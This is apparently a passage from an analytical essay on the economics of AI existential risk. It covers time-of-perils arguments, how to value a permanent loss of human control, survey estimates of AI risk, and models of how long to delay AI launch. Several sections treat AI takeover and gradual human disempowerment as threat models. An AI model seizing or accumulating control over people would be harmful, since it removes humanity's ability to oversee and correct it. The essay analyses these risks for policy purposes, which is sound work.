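Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. If both can expect long lives afterwards, the first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do today.

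The later period of safety must also be uninterrupted. If a 20% risk of extinction returned once every ten centuries, with almost no risk in between, surviving this century would add about 50 centuries on average, and the stakes would be only 125 times as large as they are for people alive today.

Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis probably false in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. The later paper concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive, though it raises much the same objections. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be even more powerful. They therefore need a reason to expect protection to improve faster than the dangers grow.

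Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this idea too vague and tests it by considering specific improvements, such as a world government. Some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would care for at most 20 times as many people as the government of such a country does. It would therefore have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk, but the hypothesis requires the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

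Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument that the risk will eventually fall, which Thorstad considers among the best. In his model, consumption increases the risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they shift workers and research into safety, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. But most of the danger that worries pessimists comes from new technology, not consumption, and safety research can also create danger, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, which they have little incentive to do when each country bears only part of the loss.

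Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. A hostile AI system that had taken over Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too.

### Could AI end the dangerous period?

Thorstad's paper does not address the reply that matters most for AI safety, which is that a well-controlled AI system might itself end the other dangers, for instance by giving one actor the power to manage them. Thorstad sets this reply aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper, and in the forum version of his 2022 paper he limits his doubts to arguments "which do not appeal to AI".

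Carl Shulman, in a 2022 comment on the forum reference page *Time of perils*, gives seven reasons to expect risk to fall to near zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Safe AI could block threats from unsafe AI, and AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Shulman supplies mechanisms, which Thorstad's critics have often failed to do, but nobody has shown that any of them would keep risk so low for so long.

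Matthew Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that a model with constant risk is also unsuited to AI. Nuclear war can happen in any year that the weapons exist, but the danger from AI more capable than people may not return if humanity survives its arrival. In his own judgement, there is a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign AI with a permanent lead over its rivals, will secure humanity's long-term survival.

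Rendall also objects to using a single rate of risk when nobody knows the rate. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.01% a year, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally plausible should put the chance at about 18%, which is half the optimistic figure but about 4,000 times the pessimistic one.

The same averaging works for the time of perils. If the risk falls to 0.01% after this century with probability p, and otherwise stays at 20%, the expected stakes are 25,000 × p + 12.5 × (1 − p) times the stakes for people alive today.

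| Chance that the risk falls to 0.01% | Stakes compared with the living alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 |
| 5% | 1,300 |
| 1% | 260 |
| 0.1% | 37 |
| 0.001% | 13 |

Even a 1 in 2,000 chance that the hypothesis is true doubles the expected stakes. Bentham's Bulldog gives an illustrative estimate of 1%, multiplying a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible by a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell likewise argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, so the hypothesis can't be dismissed just because the case for it is inconclusive.

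Thorstad (2025) replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that his critics assign these probabilities without arguing for them. The strong version of the hypothesis combines four claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for a million years or longer without exception. He sees no reason to give this combination a starting probability of 1%, or even 1 in 100,000. He adds that people can also invent scenarios with huge stakes on the other side, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone. He also argues that if critics concede a factor of 100 on this point, another on population and more on moral theory, little of the estimated value will eventually remain.

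Yetter-Chappell replies in the comments that such scenarios are far less credible than a fall in risk, and that the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. He has the better case on the modest version in the table, since humanity bringing a dangerous technology under control is much less far-fetched than an arbitrary dictator. Thorstad's case is stronger against a billion years of safety, where much depends on whether the probability falls as fast as the payoff grows. Bentham's Bulldog thinks any doubt that it does leaves the expected value huge. Arepo, a commenter on the post, replies that in ordinary life, bigger rewards on offer are usually worth less in expectation.

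### AI safety when the other risks remain

If the case for AI safety depends on AI ending the dangerous period, it depends on how AI affects the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 includes 10% for AI, so the other risks come to about 7% a century. If humanity survives the arrival of AI and those risks stay where they are, it gains about 13 centuries, worth 34 times the value of the people alive today. If AI lowers the other risks to 0.01% a century, the multiple rises to 25,000. If AI doubles them, perhaps by making weapons easier to build, the multiple falls to 17. The same cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe can therefore be worth over a thousand times more if AI lowers the other risks to 0.01% than if it doubles them.

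A permanent ban on advanced AI, even if it worked perfectly, would remove the 10% risk from AI but leave the 7% risk from other causes in every later century. If AI is the only way to end those other risks, then on these figures building it has a higher expected value than the ban as long as it has at least about a 1 in 7,000 chance of ending them. A temporary delay that makes AI safer doesn't have this drawback, because humanity could still use AI to end the other risks later.

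The commenter mhendric points out how much the argument has changed. It began with a dangerous technology and a great many future people. It now also assumes that the technology, in the right hands, will remove nearly every other danger, which people who don't expect superintelligent AI won't accept. Mhendric also notes that hardly any published estimates of the value of a safety programme model these steps.

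### Other risks to people alive now

Continuing extinction risk also reduces the value of saving people alive today, since a person saved from an AI catastrophe may die in a later one. But it reduces this value much less than that of future generations, because most people alive today will die of ordinary causes within a few decades. If everyone has 40 years left, a 20% extinction risk per century reduces the average to a little over 38 years, a loss of about 4%. At 1% per century, the loss is about 0.2%. Even a 10% risk per decade reduces the value by only 18%, which raises the $10 billion programme's break-even risk reduction, counting only living Americans, from about 2.9 to 3.6 in a million. Thorstad accepts that his models do little to challenge measures that are justified by their benefits to people alive today.

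## What is permanent loss of human control worth if nobody dies?

If AI systems took permanent control of governments, armies and the economy but everyone survived, a calculation based on the value of a statistical life (VSL) would show no loss, because it counts only deaths. In a calculation that includes all future generations, the same event may be nearly as bad as extinction.

The two calculations give different results because most of what humanity might lose lies beyond the lives of people alive today. If AI systems let people live contentedly on Earth but keep the rest of the universe for themselves, the human future shrinks from 10²⁴ people to 10¹⁴ on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, one ten-billionth of its expected size. For someone who counts only human lives, that is practically the same as extinction. But the total view also counts any wellbeing the AI systems have, so on that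 view a takeover by flourishing digital minds might be no loss at all.

Even a small loss per life adds up over enough lives. If losing control makes every life 1% worse and the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, a $10 billion programme to prevent it needs to reduce the risk by only 1 in 100 billion to break even. If only living Americans count, it needs to reduce the risk by about 3 in 10,000.

### What the survey figures include

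The best-known estimates of AI risk combine death and disempowerment in one number. The newest large survey of AI researchers, by AI Impacts, collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. The average estimate of this combined risk was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

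In the 2023 round, researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording reproduced in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). A researcher who answered 10% might have meant a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. Using the whole 10% as the chance of dying would be nearly right in the first case but would overstate the risk of death tenfold in the second.

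The word "similarly" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have left out a comfortable life under AI rule because they didn't think it was as severe as extinction, so their estimates would include only worse kinds of disempowerment, such as mass imprisonment. Others may have counted any permanent loss of control, which would make non-fatal outcomes a larger share of the total but less bad on average.

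Reports of these estimates often fail to distinguish extinction from loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 2023 survey's average of 14.4% for the next hundred years as "extinction risk", although that question also covered disempowerment. Chivers's September 2026 article, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, mentions extinction in its title but quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A mortality calculation can use his estimate directly, though it is one person's view.

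Subtracting a forecast of extinction from a forecast of both outcomes combined does not give a reliable estimate of the non-fatal share, because the available forecasts come from different people and cover different periods. In the forecasting tournament that Hazem quotes, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. That leaves 40% of the risk as non-fatal if the total is 5%, which Shulman and Thornley quote from a 2022 survey, and 70% if the total is the latest figure of 10%. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction, which raises the non-fatal share of the 5% total above 90%.

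A survey that asked about each outcome separately would help, but the answers might depend heavily on the wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the earlier rounds, cite a finding by the tournament's researchers that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

### A formula for a risk that is only partly fatal

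Let m be the share of the risk that is non-fatal, and let q be the fraction of their remaining life's value that survivors lose. If V is the value of everyone's remaining life, the expected loss from a catastrophe is:

V × [(1 − m) + m × q]

The first term in the brackets covers catastrophes that kill everyone, and the second covers those that everyone survives. Dividing a programme's cost by this loss gives the break-even reduction in the combined risk:

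break-even reduction = C ÷ {V × [(1 − m) + m × q]}

If 80% of the risk is non-fatal and survivors lose 10%, the term in brackets is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. The required reduction is then 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6, times what it would be if every catastrophe were fatal. The last column applies the formula to the $10 billion programme, with 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each.

| Loss to each survivor (q) | Increase in required reduction, m = 50% | m = 80% | m = 95% | Break-even reduction at m = 80% |
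|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 5 in a million |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 11 in a million |
| 0 | 2 times | 5 times | 20 times | 15 in a million |

The choice of q matters a great deal when nearly all the risk is non-fatal, but little when half the risk is fatal, because deaths then account for most of the loss.

The case for a modest AI programme holds under most of these adjustments. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI work breaks even if it removes about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk. If four fifths of that risk is non-fatal and survivors lose nothing, the break-even share rises to about 0.74%, which is still small.

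Their estimate of the danger itself falls more noticeably. If only a fifth of the 10% risk Ord assigns to an AI catastrophe involves deaths, the combined chance of a deadly catastrophe from AI, pandemics or nuclear war drops from 17% to just under 10% a century. An American's chance of being killed in such a catastrophe drops from about 1% per decade to slightly over half that.

The formula assumes that a programme reduces fatal and non-fatal risk by the same proportion, but many programmes wouldn't. Screening orders for dangerous DNA protects people from an AI-designed pandemic but does little to keep officials in charge of AI systems. A rule that only people may command an army might help keep officials in charge but do little to prevent a pandemic. With q at 10%, a $10 billion programme that prevents only peaceful takeovers must lower their probability by 29 in a million to break even,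 compared with 3 in a million for one that prevents only extinction. With q at zero, preventing peaceful takeovers is worth nothing to people alive today, however well the programme works. So q affects which kinds of safety work a government should fund as well as how much it should spend.

### Which losses fall on people alive now

People could lose control without any AI system seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, people lose the leverage they get from being able to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight, and institutions have less reason to look after them. David Krueger, a co-author, told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power"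 to AI as it automates the economy. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to speed this up, because firms that insist on slow human decisions will lose business to firms that don't.

People now alive would most directly lose their wages, the influence and security their savings buy, and any real say in how their country is run. If the process is gradual, these losses also come later. Suppose everyone has 40 years left and humans lose control after 20. A takeover that makes each later year 20% worse then reduces the remaining value of their lives by only 10%. People born after the takeover would lose the full 20%.

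To set q, an analyst has to compare life after a takeover with life in the world the programme would bring about, and leave out any loss that would occur in both. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning by replacing them in most tasks. But people could lose their jobs to AI systems that remain under full human control, and a programme that only kept those systems under control wouldn't bring the jobs back.

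### Setting q with health weights and gambles

Health economists put numbers on conditions that make life worse without ending it by using quality-adjusted life-years, which give a year in full health a weight of 1 and a year no better than death a weight of 0. By Lewis's comparison, setting q at 50% implies that life under AI rule would be about as bad as life with major depression or blindness. That value seems too high for a comfortable person who rarely thinks about politics and too low for a prisoner.

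These weights leave out freedom almost entirely. EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire behind many of them, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A healthy, cheerful person under a government that could not be removed would get a perfect score, so q would be zero unless the loss of control made people ill or miserable.

One of the methods behind such weights, the standard gamble, could still be useful. Researchers ask patients what risk of immediate death they would accept for a complete cure, and treat someone who would accept up to 10% as losing 10% of life's value to the condition. They could ask the same question about political freedom. Someone who would accept up to a 10% risk of death to restore human control has a q of 10%, and that answer can include whatever the person values about freedom besides its effects on health or happiness.

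The answers would be hypothetical, though, and people may overstate their courage to an interviewer. Dissidents and soldiers have actually taken such risks, but they are a small and unusual group. They also often act for their children or their country, so their choices don't show how much a person values freedom for the rest of their own life.

### What people would pay for political freedom

The method of estimating q that fits best with the VSL is to ask people what they would pay for a small cut in the risk of losing control. If they would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and $100 to avoid the same chance of spending the rest of their lives under a government nobody could ever change, q is 10%. If they would pay $500 to avoid the second risk, q is 50%.

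People give lower answers when asked about a guaranteed loss instead of a small risk, because they can't pay more than they have. If a year of life is valued at $250,000, even someone who would give up all of the average American's $56,000 a year of consumption to remain free would show a q of only 22%.

Economists can also estimate the value of freedom from what people give up to leave dictatorships. But emigrants usually move for higher wages and physical safety as well as freedom, and those who value freedom most are the most likely to go. Emigration also depends on having a free country to move to, and a worldwide loss of control would leave none.

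Payments also don't capture the public side of political freedom, which has no market price because nobody can buy a share of democratic government. Surveys could ask people what tax they would accept to protect it. But some respondents would be paying for their own freedom and others for everybody's, and adding up the second kind of payment could count the same freedom many times.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how hard it is to compare these losses. Among its experts, 23.5% named the centralisation of power as one of their top three concerns for the next five years, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.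 At $10 million per life, a million deaths are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The definition is a reasonable way to separate serious events from minor ones, but a government can't use it to work out how many dollars or lives democracy is worth.

### Wellbeing under authoritarian rule

Life under a dictatorship is the closest familiar example of life without political control. Researchers could compare how satisfied people are with their lives in free and unfree countries. Suppose people with similar incomes and health rate their lives at 7 out of 10 in free countries and 6 in unfree ones. The value of q then depends on the rating at which life is no better than death. If that rating is 0, people in unfree countries lose one point out of seven, so q is 14%. If it is 2, q is 20%, and if it is 5, q is 50%. Nobody knows what that rating is, so q could vary more than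 threefold even if everyone agreed on how satisfied people are.

The ratings are also hard to trust. People in a police state may be afraid to complain to a stranger, and people who have never voted may not miss voting. Many people would adapt to a loss of freedom, as people adapt to some disabilities, and report being nearly as satisfied as before. We can't tell from satisfaction surveys whether adaptation makes the loss smaller or only makes people notice it less.

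Dictators also need people, because a regime that starves its workers loses output and one that loses its army usually falls. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems that do the work and the fighting would remove this protection. If they are right, ordinary dictatorships may be too mild a comparison for permanent loss of control to AI. Dictatorships are also rarely permanent, and the hope of outliving the regime may help keep its subjects' spirits up.

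These comparisons matter for milder dangers too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance of two more of the world's eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. A later generation might reverse such a change, so it isn't permanent disempowerment, but the difference could be small for a 60-year-old citizen who might not live to see the reversal.

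### Self-government apart from welfare

Many people think it is wrong to be ruled without any say, even by a ruler who always decides well. A slave with a kind master may eat better than a free labourer and still lack something important. If that is right, estimates of q based only on health and satisfaction will be too low, because they leave out the harm of having no say.

It is hard to say how much each person would lose. One vote among 150 million almost never changes a result, and people who already live under dictatorships have no effective vote to lose. Someone who values only personal influence over the government should therefore choose a very small q. The loss looks larger to someone who values being part of a self-governing people, because self-government would end for everyone at once. It also matters to people in dictatorships who hope to govern themselves someday.

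A government could report this value separately instead of including it in q. Officials might first calculate the threshold from deaths and welfare alone, then ask how much extra citizens would pay for the programme's small reduction in the risk of losing human control, not for a guarantee of keeping it. If citizens would pay $10 each, that would cover $3.4 billion of the $10 billion cost, and the programme would need only about two thirds of the original risk reduction to justify the remaining $6.6 billion.

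### If the survivors are better off

In Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, people have lost control to an AI system that shares human goals. The system makes all the important decisions, people can no longer interfere, and the economy grows at 20% to 30% a year. If they are right to rank this outcome highest, q is negative for such a takeover, and preventing it would make people alive now worse off.

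How negative q could be depends on how much extra money improves wellbeing. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and a year of life is worth $250,000, then doubling the average American's consumption raises the value of a year by about 15%, and increasing it tenfold raises that value by about 50%. Under the utility function in Jones's model, extra consumption loses its value faster, so even unlimited wealth raises the value of a year by only about 22%.

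If 80% of the risk is non-fatal, a q of −10% raises the required reduction to 8.3 times the all-fatal figure, or about 25 in a million for the $10 billion programme. At −25%, the survivors' gains offset the loss from the deaths, so no reduction in risk is worth paying for. Tripling consumption is enough to bring q to −25% under the first utility function, but no amount of wealth is enough under the second.

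But this counts the wealth as a benefit of losing control, when it may only be a benefit of having AI. If people can keep control and still enjoy most of the growth, then a safety programme reduces growth only slightly, and both worlds being compared are rich. The value of q is negative only if control and wealth conflict, for example because human supervision slows the economy. Growiec and Prettner think supervision would slow it severely, so in their view control and wealth do conflict.

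Even if the conflict is real, survivors might prefer human control for its own sake. A person who would give up 20% of life's value to live under human government is worse off after a takeover that doubles consumption, because the extra consumption is worth only 15% of life's value.

Control also protects people against later harm. After a takeover, nobody could stop the delayed extinction that Growiec and Prettner include in their model. Suppose survivors face a 1% chance each year that the system kills everyone. Someone with 40 years left would then expect to live about 33, which puts q at 18% before counting freedom or money. At 0.1% a year, q is about 2%. An analyst who includes these later deaths in q should exclude them from the fatal share of the risk to avoid counting them twice.

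Under the first utility function, doubling consumption makes up for the danger of being killed only if the yearly chance is below about 0.7%. That risk may be tolerable over a single lifetime. Over a thousand years, though, even a 0.1% yearly chance leaves humanity with only a 37% chance of surviving, and the danger continues after that. A takeover that looks harmless or even beneficial to people now alive can therefore still deprive humanity of almost its entire future.

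## How much risk should people now alive accept to get the benefits of AI sooner?

Some safety measures have downsides for people now alive beyond their financial cost. A pause in AI training delays AI's potential benefits as well as its potential harms, and people whom AI might have cured will die in the meantime. A calculation limited to people now alive has to include those deaths as a harm of the pause.

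The maximum acceptable risk is the highest chance of catastrophe that people should accept if the alternative is never having AI. The break-even probability for a delay is how much waiting must lower the chance of catastrophe to make up for what people lose while they wait. Someone can accept a high risk if the alternative is never having AI, and still want to wait a few years to lower it.

### Launching now or never

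Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives did much to make the case for counting all generations, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, goes well, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes badly, everyone dies at once.

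With a risk of x, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 years if nobody ever launches. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If AI would raise remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%.

The general condition also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

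Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without AI, and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. Quality of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life is twice as good after the launch, the limit rises from 97% to nearly 99% in the long-life case, and from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, while people who decline superintelligence will still die of something else within a few decades.

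### How long to wait

Developers don't have to choose between now and never, since they can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom models this by letting the risk fall by a constant percentage each year. In the meantime, people die at a constant 2.5% a year, the rate that gives them an average of 40 more years. To maximise life expectancy, they should launch when the risk has fallen to:

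(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The rate at which the risk falls is r, which is about 0.105 if the risk drops by 10% a year. If the risk is already below this level, waiting costs more life than it saves. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none | 7 months |
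| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9 years | 5 years |

Waits are short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. They can also be short when safety hardly improves, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk.

The risk at the best time to launch can still be very high. If it starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people should wait almost nine years and then launch at a risk of 32%. Their life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 if they launch immediately. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many people would die before it happened.

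Discounting reduces the value of the benefit, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a 3% discount rate lowers the maximum acceptable risk for a choice between now and never to about 44%, less than half the original figure. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from eight months to about two and a half years.

Better lives after the launch have the opposite effect. If they are twice as good, the same person with a 3% discount rate accepts a risk of up to 72% in the choice between now and never, and launches at once in the other example. Beyond a certain point, further improvements hardly matter, because the decision then depends on weighing the chance of dying before the launch against the chance of dying in it. Impatience normally favours waiting because it makes distant years count for less, but when life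 after the launch would be far better, an impatient person wants it to start sooner.

Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin for a doubled lifespan if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom models this caution with a function, based on estimates from health economics, in which each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, this function lowers the maximum acceptable risk from 72% to about 61%. With no discounting or improvement in quality, the maximum falls only from 97% to about 93%. The health economics estimates describe choices about lives of ordinary length, though, and nobody knows whether people would treat a gamble for 1,400 years the same way.

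In a more detailed version, the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Safety researchers make moderate progress before the most capable systems exist. Once one does, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress over weeks or months, another year or so of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. For many initial levels of risk, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then holding it back for a few months to a few years.

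If developers can run safety tests, they do better to let the results determine when they launch than to fix a date in advance. In Bostrom's simulation, developers don't initially know whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and they run a new test each time safety work removes another 20% of the risk. They do better by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The tests only help if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

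### What a one-year delay must achieve

The break-even for a short delay can be found by comparing lives with lives. Suppose a fraction m of the population dies each year, and a launch today would succeed with probability 1 − p. A successful launch would save nearly all the people who would otherwise have died during the coming year, so waiting a year costs m × (1 − p) of the population in expectation. If the wait lowers the chance that everybody dies by d, it saves d of the population. The two are equal when:

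d = m × (1 − p)

This leaves out the ordinary year that people live while they wait, which is tiny compared with 1,400 years.

At a 20% risk and Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. The actual death rate is far lower. He reports about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is slightly under 0.8% of the world's population. His rate is higher because in his model everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whereas real deaths are concentrated in old age, which most people now alive will not reach for decades. At the actual rate, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.6 points.

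| Risk if launched today | Required reduction, death rate of 2.5% | Share of the risk | Required reduction, actual death rate | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | 48% | 0.7 points | 15% |
| 10% | 2.3 points | 23% | 0.7 points | 7% |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 10% | 0.6 points | 3% |
| 50% | 1.3 points | 2.5% | 0.4 points | 0.8% |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the lower death rate lengthens the recommended wait before launch from eight months to about 11 years. The increase would be somewhat smaller because death rates rise as the people now alive get older. The short waits in Bostrom's basic model therefore depend heavily on a simplification that triples near-term deaths.

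Even a reduction of 0.6 points is far larger than the reductions needed to justify spending. Each day of delay loses 170,000 × 0.8 = 136,000 lives in expectation, worth about $1.4 trillion at $10 million per life. When everyone in the world counts, a $10 billion safety programme needs to lower the risk by about 1 in 8 million to break even, but a day's delay needs to lower it by about 17 in a million. A government that expects AI to end most deaths should therefore be far more willing to spend money on safety than to delay AI for its sake.

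Nobody has measured whether a year of safety work removes 3% of the risk. If each doubling of the field's total effort removes 5% of the risk, as Hazem assumed, another year at the field's present size would remove only about 0.5%. On that estimate, a one-year pause would fail the test at a 20% risk if research continued at today's pace. It could pass if governments greatly expanded the research during the pause, or if the pause came when researchers had the finished system to work with.

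### The same delay when every generation counts

When Bostrom counted all future people in 2003, he calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion. If only people now alive count, the delay must lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points, about 6 million times as much.

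The gap arises because a delay matters much less to the long-term future than to people alive today. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts to settle them a year late loses about a billionth of its future. But some people alive today will die during that year and miss the benefits of AI entirely.

The break-even figure of one in a billion, implied by the 2003 calculation, assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the year. On Ord's estimates, dangers other than AI carry an existential risk of about 7% a century, or 0.07% a year. If a successful launch would end those dangers, a year's delay has to lower a 20% AI risk by about 0.06 points to offset the risk from them in that year. This is 600,000 times the one-in-a-billion figure and a tenth of the figure that counts only present lives. Bostrom cites a model by Damon Binder that also weighs AI risk against other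 dangers, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else.

So someone who counts every generation may still care about delay. If AI would make humanity permanently safer, they should be willing to wait longer than someone who counts only people now alive, but not for millions of years.

### Growth without longer lives

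Economic growth justifies much less risk than longer life does. Before Jones turned to safety spending, he studied how much danger to accept for faster growth, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In its simplest model, society switches on an AI system that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. When society switches it off, growth stops. The best time to do so is when:

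value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

For the average American, a year of life is worth about six times yearly consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, growth divided by risk is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. With a 2% yearly risk, the ratio is 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

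How long the value of life takes to rise from six to ten depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the value of life rises slowly, so society runs the AI for 40 years and becomes 55 times richer, at a one in three risk of extinction. When θ is 2, society stops the AI after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%.

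Jones also calculates the maximum acceptable risk for a single decision to adopt AI permanently. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
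|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2 or 3, Americans are already so close to the ceiling on wellbeing that even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of death. Longer life has no such limit, because the gain and the loss are both measured in years of life. Doubling lifespan therefore raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, while infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%.

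Jones's calculation includes future births, but the same formula describes people now alive who discount their own future at 1% a year, so it can be compared directly with Bostrom's. With Bostrom's death rates, θ at 2 and no discounting, the maximum acceptable risk is about 5% if AI only speeds up growth and about 97% if it also extends life to 1,400 years, so nearly all of the case for accepting a high risk comes from medicine.

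Counting future people more heavily can raise or lower the maximum acceptable risk. When AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and θ is 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future is at stake. When AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the limit from 30% to 91%. That increase assumes that births per person don't change, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, doubling lifespans only doubles the population, and the limit is 50%. On a planet or in a galaxy that is already full, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, so even the gain from a doubled population might disappear.

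### Adding ordinary growth and a pause

In a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden (2024) points out that Jones's simplest model allows no growth without AI. When Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year while the AI is off, the best running time in the case closest to θ = 1 falls from 37 years to 15. With a more sharply curved utility function, society should never run the AI. These results assume AI produces 10% growth, and ordinary growth matters less if AI produces 30%.

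Houlden then adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases with 30% growth, the pause is a net loss because society waits longer for its wealth. The pause is worthwhile only when θ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Its largest benefit is 3.3% of the discounted value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4%.

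When society can choose the length of the pause, a long one is sometimes best. In one of Houlden's cases, society waits 5 years to lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and in another it waits 13 years to lower it to 0.27%. He first reported that pauses were worthwhile only in a narrow set of cases, but in August 2025 he announced that his code had missed some of the best solutions because of an error. With the corrected code, pausing is also optimal in other cases. Houlden warns against taking any of the numbers too literally.

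### Doubts about very long lives

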